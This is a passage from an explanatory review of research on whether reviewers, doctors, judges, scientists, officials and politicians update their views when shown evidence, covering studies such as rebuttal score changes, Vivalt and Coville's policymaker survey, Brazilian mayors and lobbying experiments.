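| ICLR 2025 | 25% | 23% | 1% |
| EMNLP 2025 | 30% | not given | not given |

The rising figures do not show that reviewers have become more open-minded, because the conferences use different scales and rules. ICLR, for example, publishes its reviews and lets authors and reviewers discuss them.

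At ACL 2018, reviewers lowered scores as often as they raised them, which would be surprising if authors' arguments were driving the changes, since authors argue for higher scores. Reviewers could also read each other's reviews at that stage, and Gao and colleagues found that the best predictor of a change was the gap between a reviewer's score and the other reviewers' scores. They trained a statistical model to predict whether each score would rise, fall or stay the same. On a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, always guessing "stay" scored 0.30, using the reviewers' initial scores raised this to 0.53, and adding the text of the rebuttal raised it only to 0.54. Specific and convincing replies helped somewhat more when a paper was near the borderline.

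Gao and colleagues attribute reviewers' movement towards their colleagues' scores to conformity. That may be too harsh, because a colleague's review contains arguments as well as a score, and one reviewer may have spotted an error that the others missed. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020) tested whether the first reviewer to speak draws the others towards their own view. The researchers varied whether a favourable or an unfavourable reviewer opened the discussion, and found no evidence that it mattered.

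Authors seem to have more influence at ICLR, where almost all score changes are upwards. The overall percentages also understate how often scores rise when authors and reviewers engage with each other. In 2025, authors left about a quarter of reviews unanswered. About 30% of scores rose when authors replied, and about 40% when the reviewer also joined the discussion. The 40% figure is partly circular, because reviewers who have decided to raise a score are likely to say so. But many rebuttals probably failed because reviewers did not give them enough attention for the quality of the argument to matter. Kargaran and colleagues found that scores tended to rise after replies backed by evidence and stay the same after vague defences, although the reviewer's first score and the other reviewers' scores were again the strongest predictors. None of this shows that rebuttals caused the increases,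 because better papers make better rebuttals easier to write.

Most changes to reviewers' scores are small, but even small changes can decide whether a paper is accepted. At EMNLP 2025, four in five changes were by half a point, and two-thirds of those crossed a boundary that could affect the decision. In a simplified model of ICLR 2026 in *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026), about 30% of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer moved their score by one level. ICLR accepts about 30% of papers, and score changes in 2024 and 2025 pushed nearly a fifth of the papers that had been in the top 30% out of that group.

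### Is an unmoved reviewer stubborn?

Authors often complain that reviewers cling to their first impressions. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which people start from an initial figure and adjust it too little. Data from real conferences cannot show whether reviewers do this, because nobody knows what score a reviewer would have given if she had understood the paper properly from the start.

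Liu and colleagues tested whether reviewers stay anchored to their first scores. They asked 108 computer science researchers to review an invented paper about software that flags untrustworthy products on shopping sites. Half saw an animated chart that ended with a strong result. For the others, the animation froze on its first frame, which showed almost no improvement. After this second group submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, had them reload the page to see the working chart, and let them revise their scores. If they were anchored, their revised scores would stay below those of the reviewers who had seen the working chart from the start.

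The frozen chart lowered the average overall score from 6.0 to 5.5 out of 10. After the correction, the average rose to 5.9, statistically indistinguishable from 6.0. Scores for how well the evidence supported the paper's conclusions recovered fully. Only 15 of the 54 reviewers who saw the correction changed their overall score, but the new evidence was worth only about half a point on average, and the reviewers as a group took most of that into account. An author would therefore be wrong to conclude that the other 72% had ignored decisive new evidence.

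The experiment was too small to rule out moderate anchoring. Its reviewers also had no reason to feel embarrassed, because a technical fault had misled them. In a real rebuttal, authors often tell a reviewer that she misread the paper, and she may resist that more. Still, the low rates of change at conferences are weak evidence that reviewers are closed-minded.

### Doctors

A doctor who acts on new evidence has to break a habit, often in a busy clinic and with a patient who expects the usual treatment. Drug companies have long sent representatives to visit doctors and change what they prescribe, and health services have copied the method with visitors who have nothing to sell. *Educational Outreach Visits* (O'Brien et al., 2007) reviews 69 trials of such visits, covering more than 15,000 health professionals. It is part of the Cochrane collection, which pools medical evidence to a common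 standard.

The typical visit programme raised the share of cases in which professionals followed the recommended practice by 5.6 percentage points. For prescribing, the effect was 4.8 points, and the middle half of the results lay between 3.0 and 6.5. Effects on other kinds of practice varied much more. If doctors had already been following the advice in half of all cases, a gain of 5.6 points would be a persuasion rate of about 11%, in the same range as the rate for canvassers who got people in New Haven to vote. Many of the programmes also included reminders or feedback, so the conversation may account for only part of the gain.

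Doctors can also be slow to drop something they already do. Cardiologists used to reopen blocked arteries days or weeks after a heart attack because they reasonably expected restored blood flow to help the heart recover. Judith Hochman and colleagues (2006) tested this on 2,166 stable patients in the Occluded Artery Trial. Over four years, 17.2% of the patients who had the procedure died, had another heart attack or developed severe heart failure, compared with 15.6% of those who received only drugs. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the trial found no sign of a benefit, and American guidelines soon advised against the procedure for such patients.

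Marc Deyell and colleagues (2011) then examined 28,780 cases at 896 American hospitals between 2005 and 2008. They found no significant fall in the use of the procedure after the trial was published or after the guidelines changed, although hospitals with more complete records showed a hint of a decline after the guidelines changed.

The hospital records list treatments but not doctors' opinions, so they cannot show why the trial did not change practice more. Some cardiologists may never have read it, and others may have thought their own patients were different. Many may have accepted the result in general and still found it hard to leave a visibly blocked artery alone. American hospitals also earned money from each procedure. Two years is a short time for a profession to change its habits, but the evidence was about as clear as a trial can provide, and official advice agreed with it.

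### Judges

If experts reason like partisans, a persuader needs to appeal to their loyalties rather than their professional standards. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Dan Kahan and colleagues (2016) tested whether they do, using 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Each participant had to decide whether someone had broken an ambiguously worded law. In one problem, they had to decide whether people who left reusable water containers in the desert had littered. Some participants read that the water was for migrants crossing the border illegally, and others that it was for workers building a border fence. This detail has no bearing on what the law means, but it strongly engages people's political sympathies.

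Members of the public tended to reach the verdict that suited their values, and the law students were only modestly better. The judges and lawyers did not divide according to their values. However, the same judges were as politically divided as anyone on the dangers of climate change and of legalising marijuana. Legal training and practice seem to have made them more impartial on a legal question, but not in general.

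The protection may be narrower than this suggests. The participants faced two short problems about the wording of statutes, with no real parties and no public watching. Constitutional cases leave more room for values, and American judges appointed by different parties vote differently on many of them. The study also tested whether judges resist an irrelevant consideration, which is different from whether they accept a good argument. Still, it suggests that an advocate who wants to move a judge on a point of law should make legal arguments, and that the same judge may be no easier to reason with about climate policy than other members of the public.

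### Whole fields over decades

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. If he was right, argument would do little to change established scientists' minds and would matter mainly to newcomers.

Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active and compared their fields with similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the field. Researchers who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more there and drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited.

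Few of the stars were journal editors or sat on funding committees when they died, so few could have used those positions to block rivals. Outsiders seem mostly to have chosen to stay away, perhaps because they did not want to challenge a leading figure in her own field. They were also less likely to enter a field where the star's former collaborators still held influential posts or formed a close-knit group.

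These results concern who writes the papers, so they do not show that eminent scientists refuse to change their minds. A field can take a new direction without anyone in it being converted. Where historians have looked at individual beliefs, age has mattered less than Planck implied. In *Planck's Principle* (1978), David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond studied how British scientists received Darwin's theory of evolution and found that age explained less than a tenth of the variation in who accepted it. Many established scientists abandoned an old position within about ten years, on a question that touched their religion as well as their work. But this case may make scientists look easier to persuade than they usually are, because the evidence for evolution was unusually broad.

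Philosophy is a useful comparison, since philosophers run few experiments and have little except argument to change each other's minds. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009 and again in 2020, and received 931 and 1,785 responses from their main target groups. Respondents said which position they accepted or leaned towards on questions such as these:

| Position | 2009 | 2020 |
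|---|---|---|
| Free will is compatible with determinism | 59% | 59% |
| There are objective moral facts (moral realism) | 56% | 62% |
| The mind is physical | 57% | 52% |
| God does not exist | 73% | 67% |

Over eleven years of books, papers and seminars, philosophers' answers to these four questions changed by at most six points. Even those changes may not reflect persuasion, because the second survey covered many more departments and younger philosophers had replaced some of the older ones. Totals can also stay stable when individuals change their minds in opposite directions. But no argument published in those years produced a shift close to the 35-point fall in confidence that a replication result produced among psychologists.

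This could happen even if philosophers are no more stubborn than psychologists. The psychologists received a new measurement that bore directly on the question. Most philosophers who answered in 2009 already knew the main arguments about free will, many from their time as students, so they had little reason to change their views when they read them again.

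## Do officials and politicians change their minds when shown research?

Officials who read research are usually judging work outside their own field. They may need to know whether free school meals keep children in school or whether a bonus gets families to save. Economists have run many trials on such questions over the past twenty years.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied how officials respond to the results of such trials. They surveyed 400 people, some at workshops that the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank held in several countries, some by video call, and some near the cafeterias at the two banks' headquarters. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were split about evenly between researchers and practitioners, who run projects for aid agencies. The policymakers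 rarely had the final say, but senior officials often have no time to read research and rely on briefings from staff like these. The workshops were meant to help officials design trials, so the officials who came were probably keener on research than most.

### How much weight a new result gets

Vivalt and Coville asked people how likely they thought each possible effect of a programme was, rather than asking only for a single estimate. This distinguishes an official who is nearly certain that a programme will raise school enrolment by 3 percentage points from one who is guessing the same figure. The researchers described a programme, such as cash payments to families, in a place where 90% of children were already enrolled. Each person used sliders to spread their probability over 15 ranges, from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 10. They then imagined seeing two repeat studies of the programme,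 one of which was randomly assigned a result 2 points above or below their own estimate, and moved the sliders again. Some people also saw a confidence interval, the range of effects that a study's data reasonably support, which was randomly assigned to be wide or narrow.

If the belief and the study's error both follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule becomes a weighted average:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (new result − old estimate)

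k = variance of old belief / (variance of old belief + variance of new result)

The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is large when a belief or a result is imprecise. Someone with a k of 0 ignores the study, and someone with a k of 1 fully adopts its result.

Suppose an official expects a rise of 3 points with a standard deviation of 1, so she is about 95% sure the true figure is between 1 and 5. A study finds 5 points, give or take 2, so its standard deviation is also about 1. Then k is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5, and her new estimate is 3 + 0.5 × (5 − 3) = 4. If the study had found 5 points, give or take 4, its variance would be 4 and k would be 0.2, so she should move to 3.4.

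In practice, only 55% of the values of k lay between 0 and 1. The rest came from people who moved away from the new results or overshot them. Some of these answers may be mistakes in using the sliders, and others may reflect reasoning that the formula leaves out. The estimated size of any bias therefore depends partly on which answers the researchers keep.

Vivalt and Coville found that people gave more weight to good news than to bad. The odds that someone relied more on the new results than on her old belief were about twice as high when the news was good. The typical policymaker behaved as if each result were about half a point better than it was. In the example, she would treat a result of 5 as 5.5 and move up to 4.25 instead of 4. She would treat a result of 1 as 1.5 and come down to 2.25 instead of 2. The pattern was weaker among people whose k lay between 0 and 1, and in that group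 it could have been due to chance.

People also paid too little attention to a study's precision. An official with this bias might use a k of 0.35 for both the precise study and the vague one and end at 3.7 each time, which is too low after the precise study and too high after the vague one. The evidence for this bias was less consistent. The typical person's answers showed it, but it appeared clearly in only one of three direct comparisons between people who saw wide and narrow intervals.

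To judge how much this matters, Vivalt and Coville simulated someone with typical biases who reads six studies, a common number for a topic in development economics. She expects a gain of 4.5 points where an unbiased reader would expect 4.1, so she is about 9% too optimistic. Her range of plausible effects is 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2, or 31% too narrow. In the simulation, the errors remained after nearly 50 studies. They are modest, but an official who likes good news and overlooks uncertainty will overrate small pilots by charities, which tend to report large, uncertain effects that shrink when a government expands the programme.

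By contrast, the psychologists McDiarmid studied changed their views more when a replication undermined a finding than when it supported one. Perhaps officials have more reason than psychologists to hope that a programme works, because they may have to run it.

Policymakers, practitioners and researchers did not differ significantly in either bias, although the survey included too few policymakers to rule out a moderate difference. But policymakers started out expecting larger effects than researchers did, and were more certain of them, despite knowing less about the programmes. Their optimism was not obviously wrong, since 36 real estimates of the effects of cash payments averaged 4.4 points and policymakers' guesses had a similar spread. Their mistake was more that each was too sure of her own guess. Vivalt and Coville suspect that the groups disagree because they have seen different evidence,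 not because they handle evidence differently.

The results changed what people wanted to fund as well as what they believed. In another part of the survey, 308 people divided real money between cash payments, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. On average, cash payments received about 36% of the money. Their share rose by 7 percentage points when the estimate for them was one point higher, and fell by 8 points when the confidence interval was wide. So people took uncertainty into account when dividing the money, even if they underrated it.

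### Sample sizes and explanations

Confidence intervals may simply be hard to understand. Vivalt and Coville tested this on 877 online workers, who could bid tokens to see a study's results before making a forecast that might win them a bonus. The table compares the average bids for the most and least precise results on offer with what someone applying Bayes' rule perfectly would have bid.

| | Most precise result | Least precise result |
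|---|---|---|
| Perfect user of Bayes' rule | 39.8 tokens | 4.9 tokens |
| Workers shown a 95% confidence interval | 22.4 tokens | 17.4 tokens |
| Workers shown the sample size | 25.9 tokens | 14.6 tokens |

Showing sample sizes helped, but the workers still responded far too little to precision. They also paid more for a 99% interval than for the equivalent 95% interval, though the two carry the same information, which suggests that many did not know what the percentages meant. Nobody ran this test on officials, so it is an extrapolation to say that showing them sample sizes would help.

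Officials consider sample size when they choose which research to use. Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, surveyed 2,079 people who work for state and local education agencies in the United States. When they chose between pairs of studies, a sample of 2,000 pupils instead of 500 made them 11 percentage points more likely to pick a study, and ten sites instead of one made them 14 points more likely. They also preferred studies from places like their own. But they had no significant preference for studies that used a lottery to decide which pupils got a place at a school over studies that compared pupils at different schools, even though federal guidance ranks experiments as the strongest evidence of cause and effect.

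Officials in poorer countries have similar preferences about research. Center for Global Development's *A Poll of Education Officials in 35 Countries* covers more than 900 senior officials. They guessed the effect of a programme of scripted lesson plans, learned what a real trial had found, and then predicted the effect in their own country. They were about 15% more likely to move towards the trial's result if it covered 800 schools than if it covered 50, although the two trials were also in different countries. Telling them the trial was randomised made no difference. Brazilian mayors would also pay more for larger studies.

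A persuader could exploit these officials' preference for large studies. If pupils with ambitious parents tend to choose a certain kind of school, a comparison of 15,000 pupils will give a precise but wrong estimate of the school's effect, because it will include the parents' influence. A study that assigned 500 pupils to schools by lottery would avoid this error but impress these officials less.

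Nakajima also measured how long a change of mind lasts. The officials first predicted how much charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, would raise maths scores in a city like Boston. Their average prediction was about 0.03 standard deviations, which is almost nothing. One group then saw researchers' estimate of 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. A second group saw the same estimate with a plain explanation of how admission lotteries make a fair comparison possible. A third group saw a forecast by fellow officials.

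| What the official saw | Weight on it at once | Weight on it six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' estimate | 35.5% | 7.2% |
| Researchers' estimate with an explanation | 34.3% | 20.2% |

Officials at first gave their fellow officials' forecast a weight of 24.8%. An official who began at 0.03 and saw the bare estimate would have moved to about 0.11 that day and fallen back to 0.05 six weeks later. With the explanation, she would still have been at about 0.07 after six weeks. The explanation didn't change how far people moved at first, so a test that ended the same day would have found no benefit from it. Perhaps people who remember how the lottery worked can still recall why they believed the result, while a bare number is easy to forget.

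When officials ranked policy issues for their own agencies in the later survey, even those who had received the explanation placed charter schools no higher than those who had seen nothing. This is weak evidence of a gap between officials' beliefs and their advice, because an official can accept that charter schools raise scores in Boston and still think that her own district has more urgent problems.

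### When a familiar programme fails

Officials should find it harder to accept that a policy does not work if their own office uses it. Briscese and List (2024) were able to test this in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*. Many American states offer families a small sum to open a tax-free savings account for college. With the Illinois treasurer's office, Briscese and List emailed 150,000 residents, offering each nothing, $10, $50 or $100 to open an account. Only 21 people opened one. All of them had been offered money, but they were still only about one in 5,000 of those who had.

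Before a conference of state treasury staff, 143 officials forecast the results of a pilot in which only four of 7,500 people had opened an account. They expected 5% to sign up without any incentive, and more with one. A randomly chosen half then learned the actual results, and everyone forecast the results of a larger trial. Officials who had not seen the pilot results expected the best incentive to raise sign-ups by about 20 percentage points, while those who had seen them adjusted almost fully to the bad news and expected about 1 point.

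However, the officials mostly applied the lesson only to the specific case they were considering. When Briscese and List later asked whether such incentives work in general, those who had seen the pilot were only slightly more likely to call them ineffective, and the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Officials whose own organisations used incentives were less likely to call them ineffective, perhaps because they had seen good results or were defending a past decision.

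Seeing the pilot also affected how officials would spend an imaginary $100,000. The share for expanding the scheme fell from 19% to 13%, while the share for testing a different idea rose from 21% to 31%. Yet the same officials seemed less keen to take part in experiments. Their stated interest in a meeting about joint trials with universities was 60%, compared with 67% among those who had not seen the pilot, and 4% clicked on links about running trials, compared with 11%. Neither difference is statistically conclusive, and only a handful of people clicked.

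If the reluctance is real, officials may sensibly fear that commissioning an honest evaluation could hurt their reputation. When Briscese and List told a sample of Americans about the failed pilot, respondents' trust in the competence of the state treasurer's office fell, although they still supported experiments. In a May plan with the same title, Briscese and List (2026) describe a follow-up to separate this fear from two other explanations, a dislike of evaluation in general and doubts about the particular study. Some officials will get extra information on why the study is reliable. If they are still reluctant, doubt about the study is probably not the reason.

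### Elected politicians

Most of the people in these surveys were employees. Two American experiments suggest that research also influences politicians, who might be expected to care less about it because they have taken public positions and need votes.

Daniel Bergan and colleagues recruited 232 mayors, council members, county commissioners and school board members for a study (*Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, Good Authority). They chose two policies that conservatives tend to like (stand-your-ground laws and a way of deterring violent crime) and two that liberals do (cash assistance and rent control). Each politician read either strong evidence, from several large studies, or weak evidence, such as a news story about one small scheme. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, and weak evidence barely changed it.

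This shows that politicians can tell good evidence from bad when someone shows it to them, but not that they end up closer to the truth. Most economists are critical of rent control, yet strong research in its favour raised support for it by more than a point. The politicians followed the studies that the researchers had selected, and they might do the same with studies selected by a lobbyist.

Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, gave American state and local politicians established expert findings on needle exchanges, bans on genetically modified crops, and rent control. Some findings were awkward for Republicans and others for Democrats. The politicians moved towards the experts in their beliefs and policy preferences, whether or not the findings suited their side. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran Lee's published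 code and got almost exactly the same results. That rules out most calculation errors, but a new group of politicians might still respond differently.

Danish research gives a less flattering picture. Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* describes experiments that tested 954 city councillors for motivated reasoning, the psychological term for thinking that aims at a conclusion someone already prefers. The councillors saw invented figures on how satisfied people were with two suppliers of a public service and had to say which supplier did better. The tables gave numbers of people instead of percentages, so the answer took some arithmetic, but only one answer was right. For schools, the numbers worked out to 84% of parents satisfied with one and 75% with the other.

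Some councillors saw a table with the labels A and B, which tested only their arithmetic. Others saw the labels "public" and "private". The role of private firms in public services is one of the main divisions in Danish local politics, and this second group misread the table more often when the right answer went against their views. Adding figures that pointed to the same answer made their prior attitudes matter more. Ordinary voters showed much the same pattern.

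In a similar experiment on care for the elderly, Christensen and Moynihan estimated that councillors would identify the better supplier from a table 92% of the time when the correct answer fully matched their views, and 57% when it fully contradicted them, which is only slightly better than guessing. For the public, the figures were 83% and 32%. Councillors were better at the arithmetic, but Christensen and Moynihan found no significant difference between the two groups in how much attitudes distorted their answers.

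### Does partisanship explain the conflict?

The idea that officials follow evidence on technical questions and resist it on partisan ones explains only some of these findings. It fits the contrast between Danish councillors and the staff who judged school meals for Vivalt and Coville. But politicians moved towards the evidence on needle exchanges, rent control and stand-your-ground laws, even though these issues divide American parties. In Denmark, the researchers found the same bias on road maintenance, which arouses much less feeling than schools, although the labels "public" and "private" may have made even roads partisan.

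The form of the evidence probably matters more. Lee and Bergan gave politicians a conclusion in plain words and measured whether they moved towards it, while the Danish researchers gave politicians raw numbers and measured whether they worked out the conclusion. A careless reader of a table can stop at the first figure that seems to support her, which is much harder to do with a sentence stating what experts have found.

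A group can also be biased in how it reads evidence and still move towards that evidence on average. As an invented example, suppose that everyone who reads a table correctly moves 10 points towards the result, and everyone who misreads it moves 10 points away. A group in which 92% read it correctly would move 8.4 points towards the result on average, and a group in which 57% did would move 1.4 points. A researcher who looked only at the direction of these shifts would miss the bias.

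Even when officials from both parties change their minds, the parties do not move closer together. *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) compared the factual beliefs of American officials and the public. The officials knew more, but the partisan gap in their beliefs was just as wide. If a Democrat who starts at 70 on some question and a Republican at 30 both read a good study and move up 5 points, they are still 40 points apart. Coppock found this kind of parallel movement among the public.

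Partisanship still seems to have some effect. Conservatives in Bergan's experiment found even strong evidence on cash assistance less convincing than others did, though there was no such gap on rent control. Briscese and List also cite Garcia-Hombrados and colleagues, who found that politicians are more willing to adopt a policy when the research comes from a source that shares their ideology. All of these experiments took place in private, in local or state government. A politician who accepts a finding about vaccines in an anonymous survey may not repeat it to a hostile crowd. A better test would give the same politicians both tables and plain summaries, on both partisan and technical subjects.

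### Aids to better updating

Some of the errors arise because the task is difficult, and researchers have had some success in making it easier. Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell found that 191 employees of American federal agencies had trouble judging a programme's worth from evaluation results. Their valuations changed too little when a programme's impact changed. Toma and Bell tested two aids, one that showed programmes side by side and one that converted total cost into a yearly cost per person reached. Both made the employees more sensitive to impact. Such aids need no training, and an agency could build them into its standard briefing form.

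Training can also help. Vivalt and Coville cite a study in which Mehmood and colleagues taught policymakers econometrics, the statistical methods economists use to separate cause from coincidence, and report that the training improved how they used evidence. Nakajima's survey suggests a reason. For each extra question an official got right on an 11-item test of scientific reasoning, she was 1.3 percentage points more likely to choose a study based on a lottery, so an official who got every item right would be about 14 points more likely to choose it than one who got none. This is only a correlation, but officials who understand what an experiment is for do have the preference for experiments that federal guidance failed to create.

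Other researchers have tried changing how officials receive evidence. Banuri and colleagues had development staff discuss it with one another, and Nellis and colleagues showed practitioners a summary of many studies instead of single results. Vivalt and Coville count both as partial successes. In their own survey, people who saw more detail about the spread of results shifted their views further towards those results. A larger shift is not always an improvement, though, and an advocate could use the same detail to make a poor study more persuasive.

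Telling politicians that they would have to justify their answers backfired in a study by Christensen and Moynihan. Both councillors and members of the public put in more effort when told this. The public became less biased, but the councillors relied more on their prior attitudes and less on the figures.

Christensen and Moynihan lean towards explaining the councillors' reaction by the job they do. Politicians who change their position risk looking unreliable to voters and colleagues, so a request to justify an answer may prompt them to defend what they have already said. Better training in statistics would do little to change that. If the reason were instead that people who go into politics are unusually attached to their opinions, voters with a strong interest in politics should have reacted like councillors, but those voters accounted for most of the public's improvement.

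## When officials are persuaded, do institutions act?

In most of these experiments, officials answered questions on a screen, and nobody checked what their offices did next. The few researchers who have checked find that institutions often act on evidence when the action is cheap and fits an existing routine, but much less often when it needs a new routine, new money or a majority of votes.

### Mayors in Brazil

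The fullest test comes from Brazil, where mayors have wide power over local schools, health care and taxes. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) report two experiments covering 2,150 municipalities, which they ran with a nonpartisan confederation whose conferences bring together thousands of local politicians.

The first experiment tested whether officials want research at all. It involved 764 officials, about half of them mayors, from 579 municipalities. Each official guessed how much a programme for young children would raise cognitive test scores in her own municipality. She then learned where such a programme had been studied and how many children the study covered. She had 100 tickets in a lottery for a free trip to the United States, and she bid the most tickets she would give up to see the study's result. The software picked a price at random, and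 if it was no higher than her bid, she paid that price and saw the result. Under these rules it is best to bid exactly what the result is worth to her, because a higher bid risks overpaying and a lower one risks missing a result she would have bought at that price.

The average bid was 45 tickets, which Hjort and colleagues valued at about $36, or less than 1% of a mayor's monthly wage. Ninety-nine percent of officials bid something. They bid about 9% more for large studies than for small ones, but no more for studies from Colombia or Jamaica than for American ones. Officials bid their own tickets, so the bids show personal curiosity rather than willingness to spend public money on research.

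Most officials saw a result whatever they had bid, because the software usually set the price at zero. On average, they gave the study about one-third of the weight and their own prior two-thirds. An official who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and saw a result of 0.1 would have moved to about 0.3. But about 28% did not change their estimate, 15% moved away from the result and 13% overshot it, although some of these responses arose because the tablet accepted answers only in steps of 0.1. Unlike Vivalt and Coville, Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials gave more weight to good news.

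The officials paid some attention to sample size, but probably too little. If sample size were all that mattered, someone applying Bayes' rule would have given the Colombian study of 1,420 children about 11 times as much weight, relative to their prior, as the Jamaican study of 130. The officials gave it 1.8 times as much. Those who ended up with a higher estimate because of the study they happened to see also bid more for practical advice on setting up a programme. These bids, made on a tablet, are a step towards action, but they don't show that anyone went on to set up a programme.

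The second experiment measured what municipalities did. In late 2016, the confederation held a conference for mayors who were about to start a four-year term. Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors in their sample and invited them to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. A Brazilian instructor showed them a sample letter reminding residents to pay their taxes and described trials of such letters. In Peru, for example, a plain reminder had raised compliance by 10%, and a letter adding that most people pay on time had raised it by 20%. The mayors left with a printed summary.

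About 38% of the invited mayors attended the session. Between 15 and 24 months later, callers phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders, without knowing which mayors had been invited. In the control group, 32% did. Attending the session raised the figure by about 10 percentage points. Since 68% of municipalities would not otherwise have sent reminders, this is a persuasion rate of about 15%, similar to that of the canvassers in New Haven.

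Hjort and colleagues compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they had not, because the mayors who came were younger, better educated and perhaps keener than those who stayed away. They then scaled up the difference to allow for the low attendance. Out of 1,000 invited mayors, about 379 would attend and about 39 municipalities would start sending reminders as a result. That is close to the 47 successes in 1,000 in the invented example of the research institute's briefs.

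The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from about zero to 21 points. It also relies on what people said over the phone. But tax officials, who had not attended the session and had less reason to please its organisers, reported almost the same increase as the mayors. The officials' estimates of how well reminders work had also become more accurate, so the information seems to have spread through the town hall.

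It is less clear that the evidence itself made the difference. Some mayors may have learned at the session that reminder letters existed, and all of them saw an example they could copy. A recommendation from the same people without the evidence might have worked as well.

This was an easy case in almost every respect. Reminder letters are cheap and simple, bring in money, and have no organised opponents, and a mayor can order them without asking anyone to give up a budget. An organisation that the mayors trusted hosted the session, just before they took office. Even so, about 85% of the attending mayors whose municipalities would not otherwise have sent reminders didn't send them. A programme for young children would have been much harder, since it needs trained staff and money every year. Hjort and colleagues did not measure whether any municipality started one.

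### American cities that ran their own trials

Officials should find evidence easiest to use when they helped produce it. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural science to public services, helped 30 American cities run 73 randomised trials between 2015 and 2019. Most tested a letter, postcard or email, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid fine. City staff helped design the messages, and the cities dealt with legal and political objections before the trials began. On average, the messages raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from about 15%.

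DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, asked every department involved which messages it had sent since its trial. Cities went on to use a tested message after 20 of the 73 trials (27%).

| Trials | Share in which the city adopted a tested message |
|---|---|
| No improvement | 25% |
| Improvement that could be due to chance | 25% |
| Statistically significant improvement | 30% |
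| Smallest third of effects | 17% |
| Middle third | 28% |
| Largest third | 38% |
| City already sent a message of this kind | 67% |
| City created the message for the trial | 12% |

Cities were almost as likely to adopt a message that had failed as one that had clearly worked. They adopted messages with large effects more often, but that difference could be due to chance because there were so few trials. The best predictor of adoption by far was whether the city had already been sending a message of the same kind. DellaVigna and colleagues had asked 118 people, mostly researchers, to forecast the results. On average, they expected this to make a difference of 11 percentage points, but the actual difference was 55.

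The likely reason is what DellaVigna and colleagues call organisational inertia. A city that mails a business tax notice every year already has someone whose job is to send it, and that person can easily change the wording. If a city creates a reminder specially for a trial, nobody has the job of sending it once the trial ends. Whenever cities failed to adopt one of these new messages, they had stopped sending any message rather than chosen different wording.

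DellaVigna and colleagues also checked other explanations for the gap. It was about the same for emails as for paper letters, so printing and postage costs do not explain it. It also remained when they compared trials within the same city, so it does not arise merely because well-run cities send more letters. However, trials were not randomly assigned to old or new messages, and a department that already sends a letter every year may care more about the problem the letter addresses.

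Low priority seems to have been a bigger obstacle than doubt about the evidence. Years later, 14 of the 15 staff contacts whose recollections could be checked remembered their trial's result correctly. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would help them adopt successful messages, they rated priority from decision-makers highest, and stronger evidence and reminders lowest. One explained that evaluation came on top of people's regular jobs, so it got little attention unless a manager expected it. The researchers estimate that the cities achieved only a third of the improvement they would have gained by adopting every message that worked.

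Evidence did seem to matter once the routine was in place. In the 21 trials of existing messages, cities adopted the tested version in nine of the ten that showed a statistically significant improvement and in five of the other eleven. The sample is small, but it suggests that evidence has most influence on a choice somebody already has to make. DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found signs that the session had much more effect in municipalities that already sent tax letters, although another model fitted the data about as well.

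Other organisations also leave much of their evidence unused. DellaVigna and colleagues cite a review of 41 innovations funded by the American aid agency USAID, 24% of which reached more than a million people. In China, 54% of 633 policies that the government tried in some regions later became national policy. Profit does not guarantee adoption either. In a study of an American car rental firm, none of the ten branches adopted the practice of varying prices with the age of the car, which had been tested in an experiment. These organisations can't be ranked because the definitions of success differ too much.

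### Lobbying legislators

Unlike a mayor, who can order a letter sent, a legislator has only one vote among many. Lobbyists try to win those votes partly by supplying expertise. The effect is hard to measure because lobbyists choose whom to approach. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in two American state legislatures, for which three lobbyists agreed to choose at random which legislators received their information.

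| State and year | What the lobbyist provided | Support without it | Support with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern, 2016 | Face-to-face briefings on bills to help veterans | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Northern, 2016 | Emailed one-page reports on education funding | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Northern, 2017 | The same, by email and post | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Northern, 2018 | Email on student aid from the head of a trade association | 0% | 0% |

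Supporting a bill meant cosponsoring it, which publicly backs it before a vote, in the southern state and posting a tweet in the northern state. The lobbyists' information did not increase support in any of the experiments. The first three were precise enough that a gain of more than about three percentage points is unlikely.

The northern experiments are a narrow test of lobbying, however. In 2016 and 2017 the lobbyist asked every legislator in the experiment to tweet but sent the report to only some of them, so the results measure only what the report added to the request. A tweet is a minor favour, and a lobbyist may prefer a private conversation with a committee chair. The experiments left out party leaders because the lobbyists did not want chance to decide which leaders they approached. They also took place after other people had written most of the bills, and getting one clause into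 a draft may achieve more than winning twenty cosponsors.

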